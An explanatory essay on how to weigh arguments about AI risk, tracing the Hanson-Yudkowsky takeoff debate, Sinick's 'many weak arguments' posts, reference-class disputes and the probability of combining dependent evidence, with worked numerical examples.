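# Many weak arguments or one strong argument: how to weigh the case for AI risk

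## What is being disputed, and how did it grow out of the 2008 debate on AI takeoff?

People who estimate the risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often agree on much of the evidence but reach very different estimates because they weigh arguments differently. Some rely on one detailed causal account and accept its conclusion. Others collect many separate considerations, each inconclusive, and accept the conclusion most of them support. This choice of method matters a great deal for predictions of "takeoff", the rise from AI about as capable as a person to AI far more capable than anyone. A takeoff is fast if society has no time to adjust to it.

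Suppose Ruth and Tom accept the same facts about AI. Ruth reasons that an AI able to do AI research could improve its own design, that the improved version could improve it again, and that nothing obvious would halt the process near the human level. She therefore expects a fast takeoff. Tom cannot find a mistake in this argument, but he thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely because economic growth has very rarely jumped to a much faster rate, many experts expect slower progress, and earlier technologies for building better technology did not let one team get far ahead of everyone else. More facts about AI might help them, but they would still disagree about how far to trust Ruth's argument.

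The question is now practical. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that there is a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within the coming decade. The names for the two styles of reasoning are older. Jonah Sinick contrasted "many weak arguments" with "one relatively strong argument" in 2013, and Holden Karnofsky contrasted "cluster thinking" with "sequence thinking" in 2014.

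### Some terms from probability

A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given another. A flight might have a 20% chance of arriving late in general, and a 90% chance given that it left an hour late. The 90% figure is usually written P(late arrival | late departure).

Ruth's argument is *conjunctive*, meaning that every step has to hold. Similarly, a traveller might have to catch a train and then a bus. If she has a 90% chance of catching the train and, once she has caught it, an 80% chance of catching the bus, her chance of arriving is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. A *disjunctive* argument needs only one of several routes to work. If someone is locked out of her flat and two friends each have a 50% chance of holding a spare key, the chance that at least one of them has it is 1 − (0.5 × 0.5), or 75%.

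The calculation about the keys assumes *independence*, which means that learning one friend has no key doesn't change the chance that the other has one. If the friends share a flat and keep their keys in the same drawer, the assumption fails, and asking the second friend adds little to the chance of finding a key.

Tom's considerations are pieces of evidence, and the strength of each is its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if the claim is false. Suppose the pavement is wet on 90% of mornings after rain and on 10% of other mornings. A wet pavement has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of rain. If the odds of rain were 1 to 3 beforehand, they are now 9 to 3, a probability of 75%.

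### Inside and outside views

Much of the dispute uses a distinction from the psychology of planning. Someone who takes an *inside view* predicts from the causal details of the case at hand. Someone who takes an *outside view* sets most of those details aside and predicts from how a *reference class* of similar past cases turned out. Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, describes one of the experiments behind the distinction. People who first wrote down where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish about four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so the detailed planning had made the forecasts worse.

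Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were already arguing about how far that finding reaches on a mailing list in October 2005. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) held that an outside view needs cases almost as alike as repeated draws from one distribution, and that the arrival of AI has no such cases. Hanson had suggested taking as the class all the occasions on which somebody predicted an event and called it unlike anything before, and counting how often the event then happened. Yudkowsky objected that people who put together a class after forming an opinion will tend to choose one that suits it. Hanson (2005) replied under the same title that inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement.

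### The 2008 debate

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated AI takeoff at length on a blog they shared, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a takeoff that is both fast and local. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate's predictions, quotes his definition, in which "fast" means weeks or hours and the resulting AI could soon deliver technology that would take humans decades. Yudkowsky expected such a takeoff mainly because he thought an AI redesigning itself would feed its gains back into the process that produced them, a loop he thought earlier growth had lacked.

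Hanson also expected a huge acceleration, but one spread across the whole economy. *Outside View of Singularity* (Hanson, 2008) lists perhaps four past events in which a much faster mode of growth appeared: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. From their statistics, Hanson guessed that the economy would next come to double every week to month, instead of every fifteen years or so. Early adopters had gained an advantage in each transition, but the advantage had shrunk over time. Britain, for example, began the industrial revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe. He thought the advantage had shrunk partly because people had become better at sharing information and more dependent on one another. He therefore expected the next transition to produce moderate inequality, and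 did not expect an AI in a basement to take over the world.

Robin Hanson put under 1% on the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky's estimate was over 10%.

Hanson also cited the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s led a team that built tools in order to build better tools. The team gave the public its first sight of the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If tools that improve tools could put a small group far ahead of the world, Engelbart's team seemed a likely group for this to happen to. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky found the comparison with a self-improving AI bewildering. He thought human brains took over, and Engelbart's team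 did not, because of a difference in how quickly each one's output improved its own abilities.

By this point the argument was about method. Yudkowsky granted that engineers can calculate the path of the first moon rocket because they understand each part precisely, and that outside views work better for repetitive projects, where planners tend to be too optimistic. For new things with different underlying causes, he recommended a *weak inside view*, which means picturing the causal process and drawing only loose qualitative conclusions, and only where the support strongly favors one side. His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers produce that trend, so he would expect progress to speed up if minds running a million times faster did the engineering, though he would not offer a doubling time.

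Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compared this with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 point that a regularity in the data may not last if whatever produced it changes. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the US central bank was trying to moderate inflation. When the bank stopped trying, employers and workers changed their expectations and the trade-off shifted.

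Hanson rejected the idea that his own reasoning was superficial and Yudkowsky's deep. He argued that every description is an abstraction, which keeps some features and drops others, and he thought people should ask which abstractions suit which purpose. A hammer's texture and colour, for example, help you judge how it would look on a wall but not how hard it would be to carry around. New abstractions are easy to invent, so he wanted people to test them on familiar cases before applying them to remote ones. He relied on the economics of growth, which thousands of researchers had tried out over decades, while Yudkowsky used concepts about "optimization" that few others had adopted. In *Vet Abstractions*, a later essay, Hanson still calls the reliance on poorly tested abstractions his main criticism of discussions of AI risk.

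Yudkowsky pressed Hanson on how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only abstractions tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some imaginary observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. This is a real limit on his rule, but observers with newly invented concepts would not necessarily have done better. Yudkowsky found it hard to think of any historical episode in which a weak inside view had conflicted with a plain extrapolation and one could check which was right. So neither man could point to a track record for his method on questions of this kind.

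### Competing reference classes

The accuracy of an outside view depends on its reference class, and the method has no rule for choosing one. Shortly before the debate, Yudkowsky (2008) made this point in *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue in which Plato argues that life must follow death because waking follows sleep. Plato's opponent asks why life should not be like a candle, which burns down and stays out. Each finds his own comparison obvious and has no way to persuade the other.

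The same thing happened with AI. Hanson compared self-improving AI to farming and industry. The futurist Ray Kurzweil compared it to Moore's law. A commenter on the forum LessWrong grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had come true 0% of the time. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis". If he had to play, he said, he would choose the origin of life and the shift from evolution's designs to human ones, a class in which anyone expecting more of the same would have been badly wrong. He complained that whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that it was like farming, the origin of life, or a failed prophecy.

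He thought causal models were better here because people can look inside a model they disagree with and check its parts. This is a fair point about how to argue usefully, but a weaker one about who is right. In his own dialogue, he gives Plato the last word on this, and Plato says that two people who argue about causes may only be coming to agree on something foolish.

Yudkowsky also objected to the forecast's precision, because he did not believe anyone could know that the next growth mode would double in "between a month and a year". Hanson's original figure was a week to a month. But Hanson was less sure of his series than this suggests, and in the 2008 exchange he gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that it would not continue roughly as before.

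Hanson (2013), in *Foom Debate, Again*, also denied believing in one true analogy. He treated past growth as a weak starting point. Over the last few million years, many dozens of factors affecting growth had come and gone, but the overall rate had risen greatly and stayed up only three times. He therefore thought a new factor, such as an AI's ability to redesign itself, was unlikely to cause a foom unless well-tested categories marked it as special. This argument is more careful than the version Yudkowsky attacked, but it leaves open whether the ability to redesign a mind is just one more factor among dozens, which is roughly what the two had been arguing about in 2008.

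A reference class can also mislead when nobody disputes it. In a 2019 interview with the research group AI Impacts, Hanson said that AI was probably at least a century away and that, from an outside view, the current boom did not seem different from earlier ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the best models of early 2023 did little better than guessing on science questions that need a lot of reasoning, and that within a few years the best models outscored PhD-level experts. Earlier AI booms were a poor guide to this one, although that does not show whether a takeoff would be local.

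### Muehlhauser's proposal

In July 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested a way to combine outside and inside views in *Model Combination and Adjustment* (Muehlhauser 2013). He argued that an outside view works best when the reference class has a causal structure like that of the case at hand, and an inside view works best when we understand the causes well and know of few similar cases. For questions that meet neither condition, he thought it a mistake to rely on any single reference class. He proposed using several, weighting each by its relevance, and then adjusting the result with any inside knowledge available. He saw this as the same idea as Sinick's many weak arguments and what statisticians call model combination.

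His example is choosing a restaurant on a first visit to San Francisco. Online reviews, your friend Jade's opinion and your usual preference for Asian food each give you an outside view of how much you will enjoy a place. You weight these by how reliably each tends to predict your enjoyment, and you set off for Osha Thai. Then somebody hands you a miracle fruit, which you know contains a molecule, miraculin, that binds to the taste buds and makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour. None of your outside views accounted for that, so you adjust and predict that you will not much enjoy this meal.

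Muehlhauser also wanted people to stop saying "the outside view" and say "an outside view" or "some outside views". Saying "the" favours one reference class, which encourages too much confidence in it. It can also end a conversation, whereas talking about several outside views prompts people to discuss how much weight each should get.

He did not think inside views should always give way. His example in their favour was the speed of single processors, which rose steadily for decades and then stalled in 2004 because of power use and heat, as people who understood the physics had reason to expect. A commenter suspected that this was hindsight. In the same thread, a researcher who had checked the industry's forecasts for Muehlhauser reported that the industry had warned of a possible wall in about 2003 to 2005. But the researcher found nobody who had predicted that progress would actually hit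 it, and the 2001 to 2005 editions of the forecasts still projected chip frequencies that proved far too high. Knowing the causes had helped people identify the danger in time, but had not led to a confident forecast.

In its simplest form, the proposal is a weighted average of the estimates from different classes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a fast local takeoff is 1% judging by past growth transitions, 0% judging by failed prophecies and 60% judging by the origin of life. Tom might give these classes weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which comes to about 7%. Ruth might prefer 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which comes to about 18%. They still disagree, but by much less than if each had insisted on a single class, and they can see that nearly all of the gap comes from the weight on the origin of life.

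The weights are harder to set for AI than for restaurants. A diner can remember how often Jade has been right, but nobody has a record of how well farming or the origin of life predicts the effects of self-improving AI. The adjustment is also hard to set. Ruth could say that self-improvement is like the miracle fruit, a known cause that the reference classes leave out. Tom could reply that people have tasted miracle fruit and chemists have studied miraculin, while her mechanism is still a conjecture. How large an adjustment she may make depends on how far one can trust an untested causal argument. Muehlhauser's only advice on this was to be very careful.

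## What was the 2013 case for relying on many weak arguments?

Jonah Sinick trained as a mathematician, and he used to judge important questions much as Ruth does. In *Many weak arguments vs. one relatively strong argument*, Sinick (2013) explains that he looked for a single fairly strong argument that would decide whether donors should fund work on AI risk. Any such argument depended on further questions, such as what kind of AI people would build by default. He spent a lot of time on these and hoped his opinion would settle down, but it kept changing, often by a lot, whenever he learned something new.

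He was right to see this as a bad sign. If someone's probabilities are accurate on average, then after she puts 90% on a claim, her probability will later fall to 10% at most one time in nine. Someone who keeps swinging between 90% and 10% has been too confident each time.

Sinick noticed that on questions without clear-cut evidence, new data supported some people's earlier views more often than it supported his. This puzzled him, because some of their arguments seemed too weak to be worth mentioning. He eventually concluded that they collected many arguments and took the position that these supported as a group, rather than relying on any one. Such agreement between independent lines of evidence is usually called *consilience*. Sinick credited Holden Karnofsky and the charity evaluator GiveWell, where he had worked as a research analyst, with helping him see its value.

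### The earnings example

Sinick illustrated the method with the claim that a degree in a quantitative subject raises a student's expected earnings. He meant this as an average for students who could choose either a quantitative subject or another one. He gave six arguments for the claim and then reasons to doubt each.

| Argument for the claim | Reasons to doubt it |
|---|---|
| Graduates in subjects such as engineering, computer science and economics earn more. | They may have started with more ability or better-connected families. |
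| Outside medicine, law and management, the most prominent well-paid jobs are in finance and software, which need quantitative skills. | School-level maths may be enough for these jobs, and harsher grading may keep a student out of medical or law school. |
| Employers want intelligent staff, and a quantitative degree signals intelligence. | Students can signal intelligence in other ways, and low grades send a bad signal. |
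| Quantitative subjects measure performance more objectively, so students get more practice at testing their beliefs. | Earnings may depend more on social connections, and a heavy workload leaves less time to make them. |
| Conventional wisdom holds that these degrees pay. | Conventional wisdom is often wrong, and here it probably comes from the same correlation between degrees and earnings. |
| Sinick's clever friends like to attack conventional wisdom, and he had never heard them attack this. | They attack only a few of the many conventional beliefs, and may share some motive for holding this one. |

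Eight years earlier, he would have concluded from a list like this that nobody could know. He now reasoned that a sceptic has to defeat all six arguments. If each has a 50% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all six fail is 0.5⁶, or about 1.5%. He admitted that the arguments are not fully independent, since the point about low grades appears twice. He was therefore about 90% confident in the claim, which he thought was high enough to act on.

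The calculation does not support that figure, because 1.5% is only the chance that all six arguments fail, not the chance that the claim is false. If only the signalling argument survives, employers do take a physics degree as a sign of intelligence. The claim could still be false, because the student's lower grades might reduce her earnings by more than the signal raises them. The claim could also be true even if all six arguments fail, because the degree might raise earnings for a reason nobody listed.

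A commenter, Vaniver, suggested a more suitable calculation using likelihood ratios. He imagined rating the first argument at 2 to 1 in favour of the claim, then cutting this to 3 to 2 to allow for differences in ability. If all six arguments were worth 3 to 2 and independent, they would turn even odds into about 11 to 1, a probability of 92%. That is close to Sinick's 90%, but ratios of 6 to 5 would give only 75%, and any overlap between the arguments would lower both results. Sinick replied that nobody can estimate such ratios precisely, and that a made-up number tends to pull later thinking towards it. He may be right, but his reply means that his 90% was an overall judgement and was not derived from the list.

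### What is wrong with a single argument

For comparison, Sinick tried to make the same case as one connected argument. Many well-paid jobs need some quantitative skill. A student below the required level could reach it by taking the degree, and a student already above it could use the degree to prove her ability to employers. But these degrees take more time and make good grades harder to get, so their value depends on the student. He thought a first-year student would find this argument useful, but less useful than the list.

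One fault Sinick found with the connected version is that it leaves out evidence that does not fit. Conventional wisdom and his friends' silence both bear on whether the degree pays, but the connected version omits them because neither is a step in explaining how it pays. He later added that people who rely on one argument usually don't notice that they are rejecting the others. They say that conventional wisdom probably confuses correlation with causation, which is a reason to trust it less, but then they ignore it altogether.

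His other complaint was that unrelated evidence forces people who rely on one argument to rebuild it. Suppose a survey finds that maths graduates tend to leave work unusually early. Someone with a list of arguments can add the survey to it and change her confidence a little, but someone whose whole case concerns skills and signals can't fit the survey into it, so she must either ignore it or start again. Sinick thought this explained why his own views had been so unstable. These problems would matter little if the original argument were almost certainly right, but he believed that arguments outside mathematics and the hard sciences are often much weaker than they look, and he cited Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasters.

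The first complaint seems stronger than the second. A careful person can write out the steps of a single argument and note which evidence bears on which step, so that evidence against one step doesn't change her view of the others. But she would still have no way to account for evidence that bears on the conclusion but not on any particular step. For example, Tom's point that many experts expect slower progress suggests that Ruth's argument for a fast takeoff may be wrong somewhere, but doesn't show where.

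In a second post, *Many Weak Arguments and the Typical Mind*, Sinick applied the method to Yudkowsky's complaint about reference class tennis. He observed that weak arguments often rely on putting something into a reference class that may not suit it. Each of his arguments about degrees does this. He proposed using many independent outside views at once, and argued that if enough unrelated classes support the same conclusion, there is no need to investigate which of them is appropriate. He thought this largely avoided the problem and generally worked better than Yudkowsky's weak inside view.

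Using several reference classes works well when they give similar predictions. For AI takeoff their predictions differ, so people could argue about which classes to include, much as Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about which single class to use.

*Many Weak Arguments and the Typical Mind* also claims that most capable people already rely on many weak arguments, and that Sinick and others like him had mistaken this for relying on a few weak ones. This style is easy to miss because a single strong argument has many steps that people need to write down, and it makes a better story than a list does. Sinick's evidence for these claims was thin, consisting mostly of his own impressions, his year at GiveWell, and a second-hand report about venture capitalists that he had not yet looked into.

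He therefore thought we should pay more attention to what such people conclude than to the reasons they give. If someone gives one poor reason for a belief, it may be one of many that she holds loosely, most of which she hasn't mentioned. This is a charitable way to listen, but nobody can check the reasons she leaves out.

He limited his claim to questions about "the human world", and said he would expect a single argument to do better on some questions about nature. But he also thought the best physicists often use many weak arguments. His model was the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler, who came to trust a formula for the sine function through several lines of evidence, without a rigorous proof. A mathematician in the comments objected that Euler's case had only a few parts, each fairly strong, and so was very different from the arguments people usually have about careers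 or politics.

### The Penrose example

The post's other example, Roger Penrose, caused more trouble. Penrose, one of the leading physicists of the late twentieth century, holds that computation alone cannot produce consciousness. *PHYS771 Lecture 10.5* summarises the argument he adapted from earlier writers. A theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel shows that a computer working within a fixed system of axioms and rules cannot prove a certain sentence about that system. Penrose argues that humans can see that the sentence is true, so human minds must do something that computers cannot. The lecture mentions glaring holes in his arguments, and nobody in the class would take his side. Nautilus' *Roger Penrose on Why Consciousness Does Not Compute* describes another theory, which Penrose developed with Stuart Hameroff. They believe that quantum effects in microtubules, tiny tubes inside neurons,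 give rise to moments of awareness.

Sinick thought Penrose was very probably wrong, because he judged that several fairly strong arguments against Penrose together easily outweighed the argument that great physicists are often right. But he now wanted to leave some chance that Penrose had seen something real and expressed it badly. In the comments he put this chance at roughly 0.5%, give or take a factor of ten. He had previously treated it as zero, which meant that a single conversation with Penrose could have completely changed his view of the world.

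Yudkowsky objected that Penrose is wrong, so the example showed the new method moving Sinick towards a false conclusion. He found this worrying unless Sinick could also show the method leading him to new true conclusions. He also thought Penrose's reputation was poor evidence. There are many famous physicists, and even if consciousness is computable, it would not be very surprising for one of them to write a widely panned book denying it, so the existence of such a book has a low likelihood ratio. He added that it would be easy to come up with many weak arguments against Penrose.

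Sinick answered that he was only hedging, and that a driver who wears a seat belt and never crashes has not made a mistake. Another commenter pointed out that nobody can call an increase in probability wrong without knowing the starting probability. If Sinick had started at one in a thousand trillion, he would have been wise to raise it. These are good replies, because any sensible method will sometimes raise the probability of something false, and a rise to 0.5% does little harm.

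Sinick had less evidence that the approach led to new true conclusions. He pointed to the earnings example, which had taken him from uncertainty to fairly high confidence, but he had no independent check that the claim was true. Elsewhere in the comments, someone gave a better example, the nineteenth-century dispute between geologists and physicists over the age of the Earth. Lord Kelvin, a physicist, calculated from the planet's rate of cooling that it was at most a few hundred million years old. Many geologists thought the rocks must have taken longer to form, and they were right, since the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Yudkowsky was asking for this sort of example, but it is only one, and the commenter picked it knowing how the dispute had turned out.

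Vaniver pointed out a different problem. Most of the arguments about Penrose, weak and strong, count against him, so someone who has just learned to rely on the agreement of many arguments should become more confident that Penrose is wrong. Sinick accepted this and added a correction to the post. He now said the example illustrates a separate principle, that any argument with a real chance of being right deserves some weight, even if it does not seem to survive scrutiny. He had tended to discard an argument once he had thought of a good reply to it.

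The principle is sound, but the evidence can carry very little weight. Vaniver suggested that Penrose's opinion might at first count as 10 to 1 evidence that quantum effects have something to do with consciousness. He would then cut this to about 101 to 100, because the physicist Max Tegmark's calculations showed that the idea did not work. Evidence of that strength would raise a probability of 1% to about 1.01%.

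### Motivated reasoning and the structure of arguments

A commenter called Unnamed argued for relying on a few strong arguments instead. People can easily invent weak arguments for whatever they already favour and dismiss weak arguments on the other side, but it is much harder to make an argument rigorous just because they want its conclusion to be true. Social circles add to the bias, since someone surrounded by supporters of a Blue party will hear many weak arguments for Blue policies and very few for Green ones. If the Greens are right about something, she is more likely to find out by comparing the best argument from each side than by counting arguments.

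Sinick agreed that this was a real weakness, but thought it smaller than it looked. He had meant that people should list the arguments on both sides and consider them together, rather than pick a position and collect arguments for it. On important questions, they should also ask their opponents to contribute. His own list had only arguments in favour of quantitative degrees, with doubts about each. He said he had at first leaned only slightly towards the claim, that he would have come across more and better arguments against it if it were false, and that nobody in the comments had offered any.

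Another commenter did not see why the arguments a person finds should depend more on the truth than on what she already believes, which seems a fair doubt. LessWrong appealed to people who were used to mathematical reasoning, so its readers' silence is weak evidence about whether maths degrees pay.

Sinick gave this commenter a better answer, which was to ask what the world would look like if a claim were true, derive four to eight independent predictions, and check them. If quantitative degrees raise earnings, for example, students who narrowly miss a place on an engineering course and study history instead should later earn less than those who narrowly get in. This method is better because a prediction can fail, whereas a search for supporting arguments nearly always finds some. But a successful prediction is good evidence only if it would probably have failed had the claim been false.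 Predicting that people believe maths degrees raise earnings would be a poor test, because they might well believe it even if it were false.

Unnamed also objected that a list hides the structure of an argument. If a traveller can reach a town by any one of five trains, each with an independent 80% chance of running, she is almost certain to get there. If she then hears that the fourth train's chance has fallen to 40%, she is still more than 99.9% likely to arrive. But if she has to take all five trains in turn, her chance starts at about 33%, and the same news cuts it to 16%. A list of considerations would show the news in both cases as one weak argument against her arriving.

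Sinick accepted this too, and recommended using both styles together. He added that it is often hard to tell whether an argument needs all of its parts or only one of them, so relying on a single argument helps less here than those who prefer it might expect. People who disagree about AI risk also disagree about whether the argument for it needs all of its parts. But this difficulty is at least as much a problem for lists, because someone who makes a list may never ask whether all of its items are needed.

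Unnamed's remaining point was that a few strong arguments usually provide most of the support for a conclusion. Sinick replied that people can keep track of four to eight weak arguments without much trouble, and that this is often enough to do better than a single strong one. He thought people could take in still more by gut feeling.

By the end of the discussion, Sinick was defending a more modest position than the post had seemed to propose. He maintained that many weak arguments can justify high confidence when there is no strong argument on the other side, though he had not switched to relying on them in every case. He also maintained that he had been wrong to ignore weak evidence completely. One commenter called this common sense. Sinick said he had known it in the abstract but had failed to act on it.

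Luke Muehlhauser thought that probability theory doesn't inherently favour either style. In his view, LessWrong attracted people from fields such as mathematics and philosophy, where relying on a single argument is normal, so its readers were more likely to do this too much than too little. If so, the post is good advice for people with that habit, but less useful for judging which style is better in general. Sinick thought that when many weak arguments fail, it is usually because they share a hidden cause, as when a bubble makes every sign about a start-up look good to an investor.

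Ten years later, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2023) wrote in *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments* that he had already concluded that one strong argument beats many weak ones, and he asked for the debate to be revived. He was responding to Ronny Fernandez's suggestion that people judge a set of arguments by its average quality. Kokotajlo had seen signs of this when people asked why he expected advanced AI soon. He would list his reasons in order of importance, and people would focus on the first doubtful one. If he could not convince them on that point, they rejected the whole set. He suspected that he would have been more persuasive if he had given only the best two.

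Fernandez thought averaging was sometimes reasonable, because a person who offers a very bad argument may have poor judgement about their other arguments too. But a weak extra argument can still be evidence for the claim, and a listener who averages will count it as evidence against.

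## When do weak arguments add up to strong evidence?

By the rules of probability, a listener should multiply the strengths of arguments instead of averaging them. If the *prior odds* are the odds of a claim before any arguments and the *posterior odds* are the odds afterwards, then for n arguments with likelihood ratios LR₁ to LRₙ:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Suppose a claim starts at odds of 1 to 4, or 20%, and we then find six arguments for it. We had an 80% chance of finding each argument if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false, so each has a likelihood ratio of 2. Together they have a ratio of 2⁶, or 64, which raises the odds to 64 to 4, or 94%. Any one of them alone would have raised the probability only to 33%.

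The formula holds only if the arguments are independent given that the claim is true, and also independent given that it is false. They need not be independent overall. For example, a wet pavement makes a wet umbrella in the hall more likely because rain causes both, but once you know whether it rained, the state of the pavement barely changes the odds that the umbrella is wet. A wet pavement and a wet parked car fail the condition, because a street-cleaning lorry could have soaked both on a dry morning. Anyone who multiplies the ratios for these two clues will be too confident that it rained.

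### Cables and hammocks

The idea that weak arguments can support one another is much older than the formula's use on LessWrong. In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), the American philosopher Charles Peirce complained that Descartes had replaced the many arguments of medieval philosophers with a single thread of inference. Peirce wanted philosophers to copy the successful sciences and trust the number and variety of their arguments more than any one of them. He thought their reasoning should be like a cable, which can hold even if every fibre is slender, rather than a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link.

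Robin Hanson drew a similar contrast between himself and the economist Bryan Caplan. He thought Caplan pictured reasoning as a long metal chain fixed at one end to something solid, so people do best to stay close to their few most confident intuitions. Hanson pictured a large hammock tied to hundreds of leaves on invisible trees. The hammock may hold even though no single leaf can be trusted much.

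Neither picture includes the condition that the arguments be independent. Peirce even wanted the fibres to be "intimately connected", but by the formula, some connections between arguments weaken the combined evidence. Hanson's hammock would fall if all three hundred leaves it is tied to grew on one rotten branch, just as many arguments fail together if they rest on the same false assumption. The person in the hammock can't check for such a branch because Hanson's trees are invisible.

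Sinick calls agreement between lines of evidence "consilience", a term from the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell. Whewell used it more strictly, for cases where a hypothesis devised to explain one kind of fact also explains a quite different kind. For example, Newton's theory of gravity accounted for the orbits of the planets and also for the slow wobble of the Earth's axis. This is strong evidence because a false theory would rarely fit facts that its inventor didn't have in mind. A list of arguments gathered for a claim lacks this advantage, because the person gathering them knew what they were supposed to support.

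### A common source

Sinick's example of how the method fails is an investor deciding whether to back a start-up. The investor notes that the sector is growing, her colleagues like it, the company's plan looks good and its people are impressive. But the sector is growing because of a bubble, and her colleagues like it because they haven't noticed the bubble either. The bubble's ideas have influenced her view of the plan, and the impressive people are there because everyone is going into the sector. Sinick made the case up and didn't know whether it happens in practice, but it shows how four signs that look separate can all have one cause.

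The possibility of a bubble matters even if the investor isn't sure there is one. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the six arguments have a common source that would produce them all whether or not the claim is true. If there is no common source, they are independent, as before. If the claim is true, the chance of seeing all six is 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.8⁶), or about 0.299. If it is false, the chance is 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.4⁶), or about 0.054. Dividing the first by the second gives a combined ratio of about 5.5 instead of 64. With a 30% chance of a common source, the ratio is about 1.6.

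| Chance of a common source | Chance of all six if the claim is true | Chance of all six if it is false | Combined ratio | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.262 | 0.004 | 64 | 94% |
| 5% | 0.299 | 0.054 | 5.5 | 58% |
| 30% | 0.484 | 0.303 | 1.6 | 29% |

A possible common source weakens the evidence almost entirely by making the arguments more likely to appear together when the claim is false. Six independent arguments for a false claim would all turn up about once in 244 times, so seeing all six would be strong evidence that the claim is true. A 5% chance of a common source raises this to about once in 19. Two people could therefore agree about the strength of every argument and still put the probability of the claim at 58% and 29%, because the first thinks a common source is unlikely and the second thinks it is fairly likely.

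More arguments of the same kind don't solve the problem. With a 5% chance of a common source, the combined ratio peaks at about 6 with five arguments, falls slightly with the sixth, and is down to 1.2 by the twentieth. Even when a claim is true, some of the expected evidence for it should fail to appear, so a long unbroken run of favourable arguments suggests that something else is producing them. After six favourable arguments, the chance of a common source has risen from 5% to about 49%.

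Suppose that five of the arguments turn up and the sixth does not. The common source would have produced all six, so the missing argument rules it out. The missing argument also counts against the claim by a factor of 3, since an argument is missing with probability 0.2 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. The combined ratio is 32 ÷ 3, or about 10.7, and the claim's probability is 73%. Someone should therefore be more confident after seeing five of the arguments than after seeing all six. This result assumes that the common source never fails to produce an argument, and real bubbles are less consistent. But it shows why people should look for evidence that a bubble would not produce.

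Scientists have a similar requirement. *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024), which discusses the first image of the black hole M87*, describes the philosopher Kent Staley's idea of *discriminant validation*. Different sources of evidence should agree when the thing they measure is present, but not when it is absent. For an image of a ring, this would mean checking that the methods don't all produce a ring from data that contain none. The investor could likewise check whether her four signs looked just as good in sectors that later collapsed. If so, their agreement is weak evidence.

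Sinick suggested examining how each argument might fail. The investor should go ahead if the arguments would fail for different reasons, since they are then probably independent, but not if they would all fail for the same reason. This is good advice, though it requires the close scrutiny of individual arguments that he associated with the other style. His own list of arguments about degrees and earnings did not fully pass this test, because the conventional wisdom it cited probably came from the same correlation as his first argument.

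### Selection by other people

The people around someone can have the same effect as a bubble. In Unnamed's example, a person hears many arguments for Blue policies because her friends are Blues. Unnamed gave two other cases. In one, a dozen studies support a claim from different angles, but the same four researchers did almost all of them. In the other, someone who knows little about nutrition reads one book in favour of low-carbohydrate diets and comes away with many arguments. In both of these cases, learning one fact about the researchers or the book's author could weaken the whole set of studies or arguments.

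Peirce described the problem in 1868. A doctor bleeds a man who is close to death from cholera, and by the next morning the man is up and about. If we knew nothing else, we could fairly infer that bleeding tends to cure cholera. But we could no longer infer this if people often recovered from cholera suddenly and the doctor knew of a hundred other trials whose results he had not reported.

Selecting which arguments to pass on can greatly weaken their combined evidence, even if each argument is sound. Suppose there are twenty possible signs of a claim, each independent and with the same probabilities as before. A friend looks at all twenty and passes on any six that favour the claim. If the claim is true, he will almost certainly find six. If it is false, he will still find at least six about 87% of the time, because he should expect to find eight on average. The six signs therefore have a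 combined ratio of about 1.14, so a listener who starts at 20% should move to 22%. If she treats them as the only six signs anyone checked, she will move to 94%.

The remedy is to ask how many signs the friend looked at and what happened to the rest. People can rarely do this for their whole social circle, because nobody keeps a record of the arguments they didn't repeat.

### When varied evidence does worse

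These problems are a reason to get evidence from sources that are as different as possible. The *variety-of-evidence thesis* in philosophy is the general claim that, other things being equal, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) showed that the thesis has exceptions.

In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or gives positive reports at random, and nobody knows which. In one example, a hypothesis starts at 50%. One consequence of the hypothesis has a 90% chance of holding if the hypothesis is true and 10% if it is false. Each instrument that tests for the consequence has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive report 20% of the time. Two positive reports from separate instruments raise the hypothesis to 77%, but two from the same instrument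 raise it to 80%.

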